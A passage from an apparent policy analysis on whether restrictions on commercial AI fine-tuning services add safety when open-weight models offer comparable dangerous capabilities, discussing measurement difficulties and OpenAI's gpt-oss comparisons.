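| Customers can't reach it through the service (*C* < *T*) | The limits help keep the ability out of reach | The limits work, but an attacker can go elsewhere |
| Customers can reach it through the service (*C* ≥ *T*) | The service creates the danger | The service adds another route, perhaps an easier one |

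There are good reasons to judge a service by comparing *C* with *A*. Restrictions hinder drug companies and security firms that want to tune the model for their ordinary work. If an attacker can download a better model, those restrictions add little safety, and the developer would do more good by guarding the models that have no open equivalent. This is plausibly true of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, since anyone can download stronger open-weight models. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it tested gpt-oss against other open models before release.

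The objection is that every developer can make the same argument. If one company relaxes its limits because an open model is just as capable, the next company can point to both, and the accepted level of danger rises without anyone being accountable. The comparison also leaves out how many people can use each route. Tuning a large open model takes skill and rented hardware, while a commercial service requires little more than a file and a payment. Relaxing the service's limits could therefore help many people who would never have managed to tune an open model, even if the best score stayed the same.

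Measuring *A* is also hard. A general index is a poor measure of a narrow dangerous skill, and the Future of Life Institute found no account of elicitation from several companies that publish open models. A developer that assumes these models are dangerous without testing them can choose whatever value of *A* suits its argument. It could instead give the best open models the same specialist training as its own, but OpenAI's researchers said they lacked the capacity to do that for every model they compared with gpt-oss. Leaving the rival models without this training was the more cautious error, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

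The comparison also holds only for a particular date. It supports leniency towards a closed model that open models overtook a year ago, but not towards one that leads them by six months in computer security. A developer that offers tuning on its newest model gives customers capabilities that no downloadable model yet has.
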